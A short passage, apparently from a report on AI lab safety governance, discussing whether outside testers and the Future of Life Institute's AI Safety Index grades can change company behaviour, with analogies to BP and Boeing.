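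Someone must also act on the findings. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who says outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour on their own. She wants companies to have a duty to fix what testers find, and clear responsibility for doing so.

Published ratings make companies easiest to compare, but raters see the least of how those companies work. Grey and Segerie reproduce grades from the summer 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. None of the seven companies got higher than a D for preparing to control future systems that match or exceed human abilities. The index grades current harms separately, using evidence such as safety benchmarks and watermarks on AI-generated content. This prevents good results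 on everyday harms from hiding poor preparation for a catastrophe, as BP's injury rate did.

A rating can show that a company has no published plan, and may embarrass it into writing one, but is much less useful for finding out whether staff follow the plan or whether they understand it, as the experts asked at Boeing.
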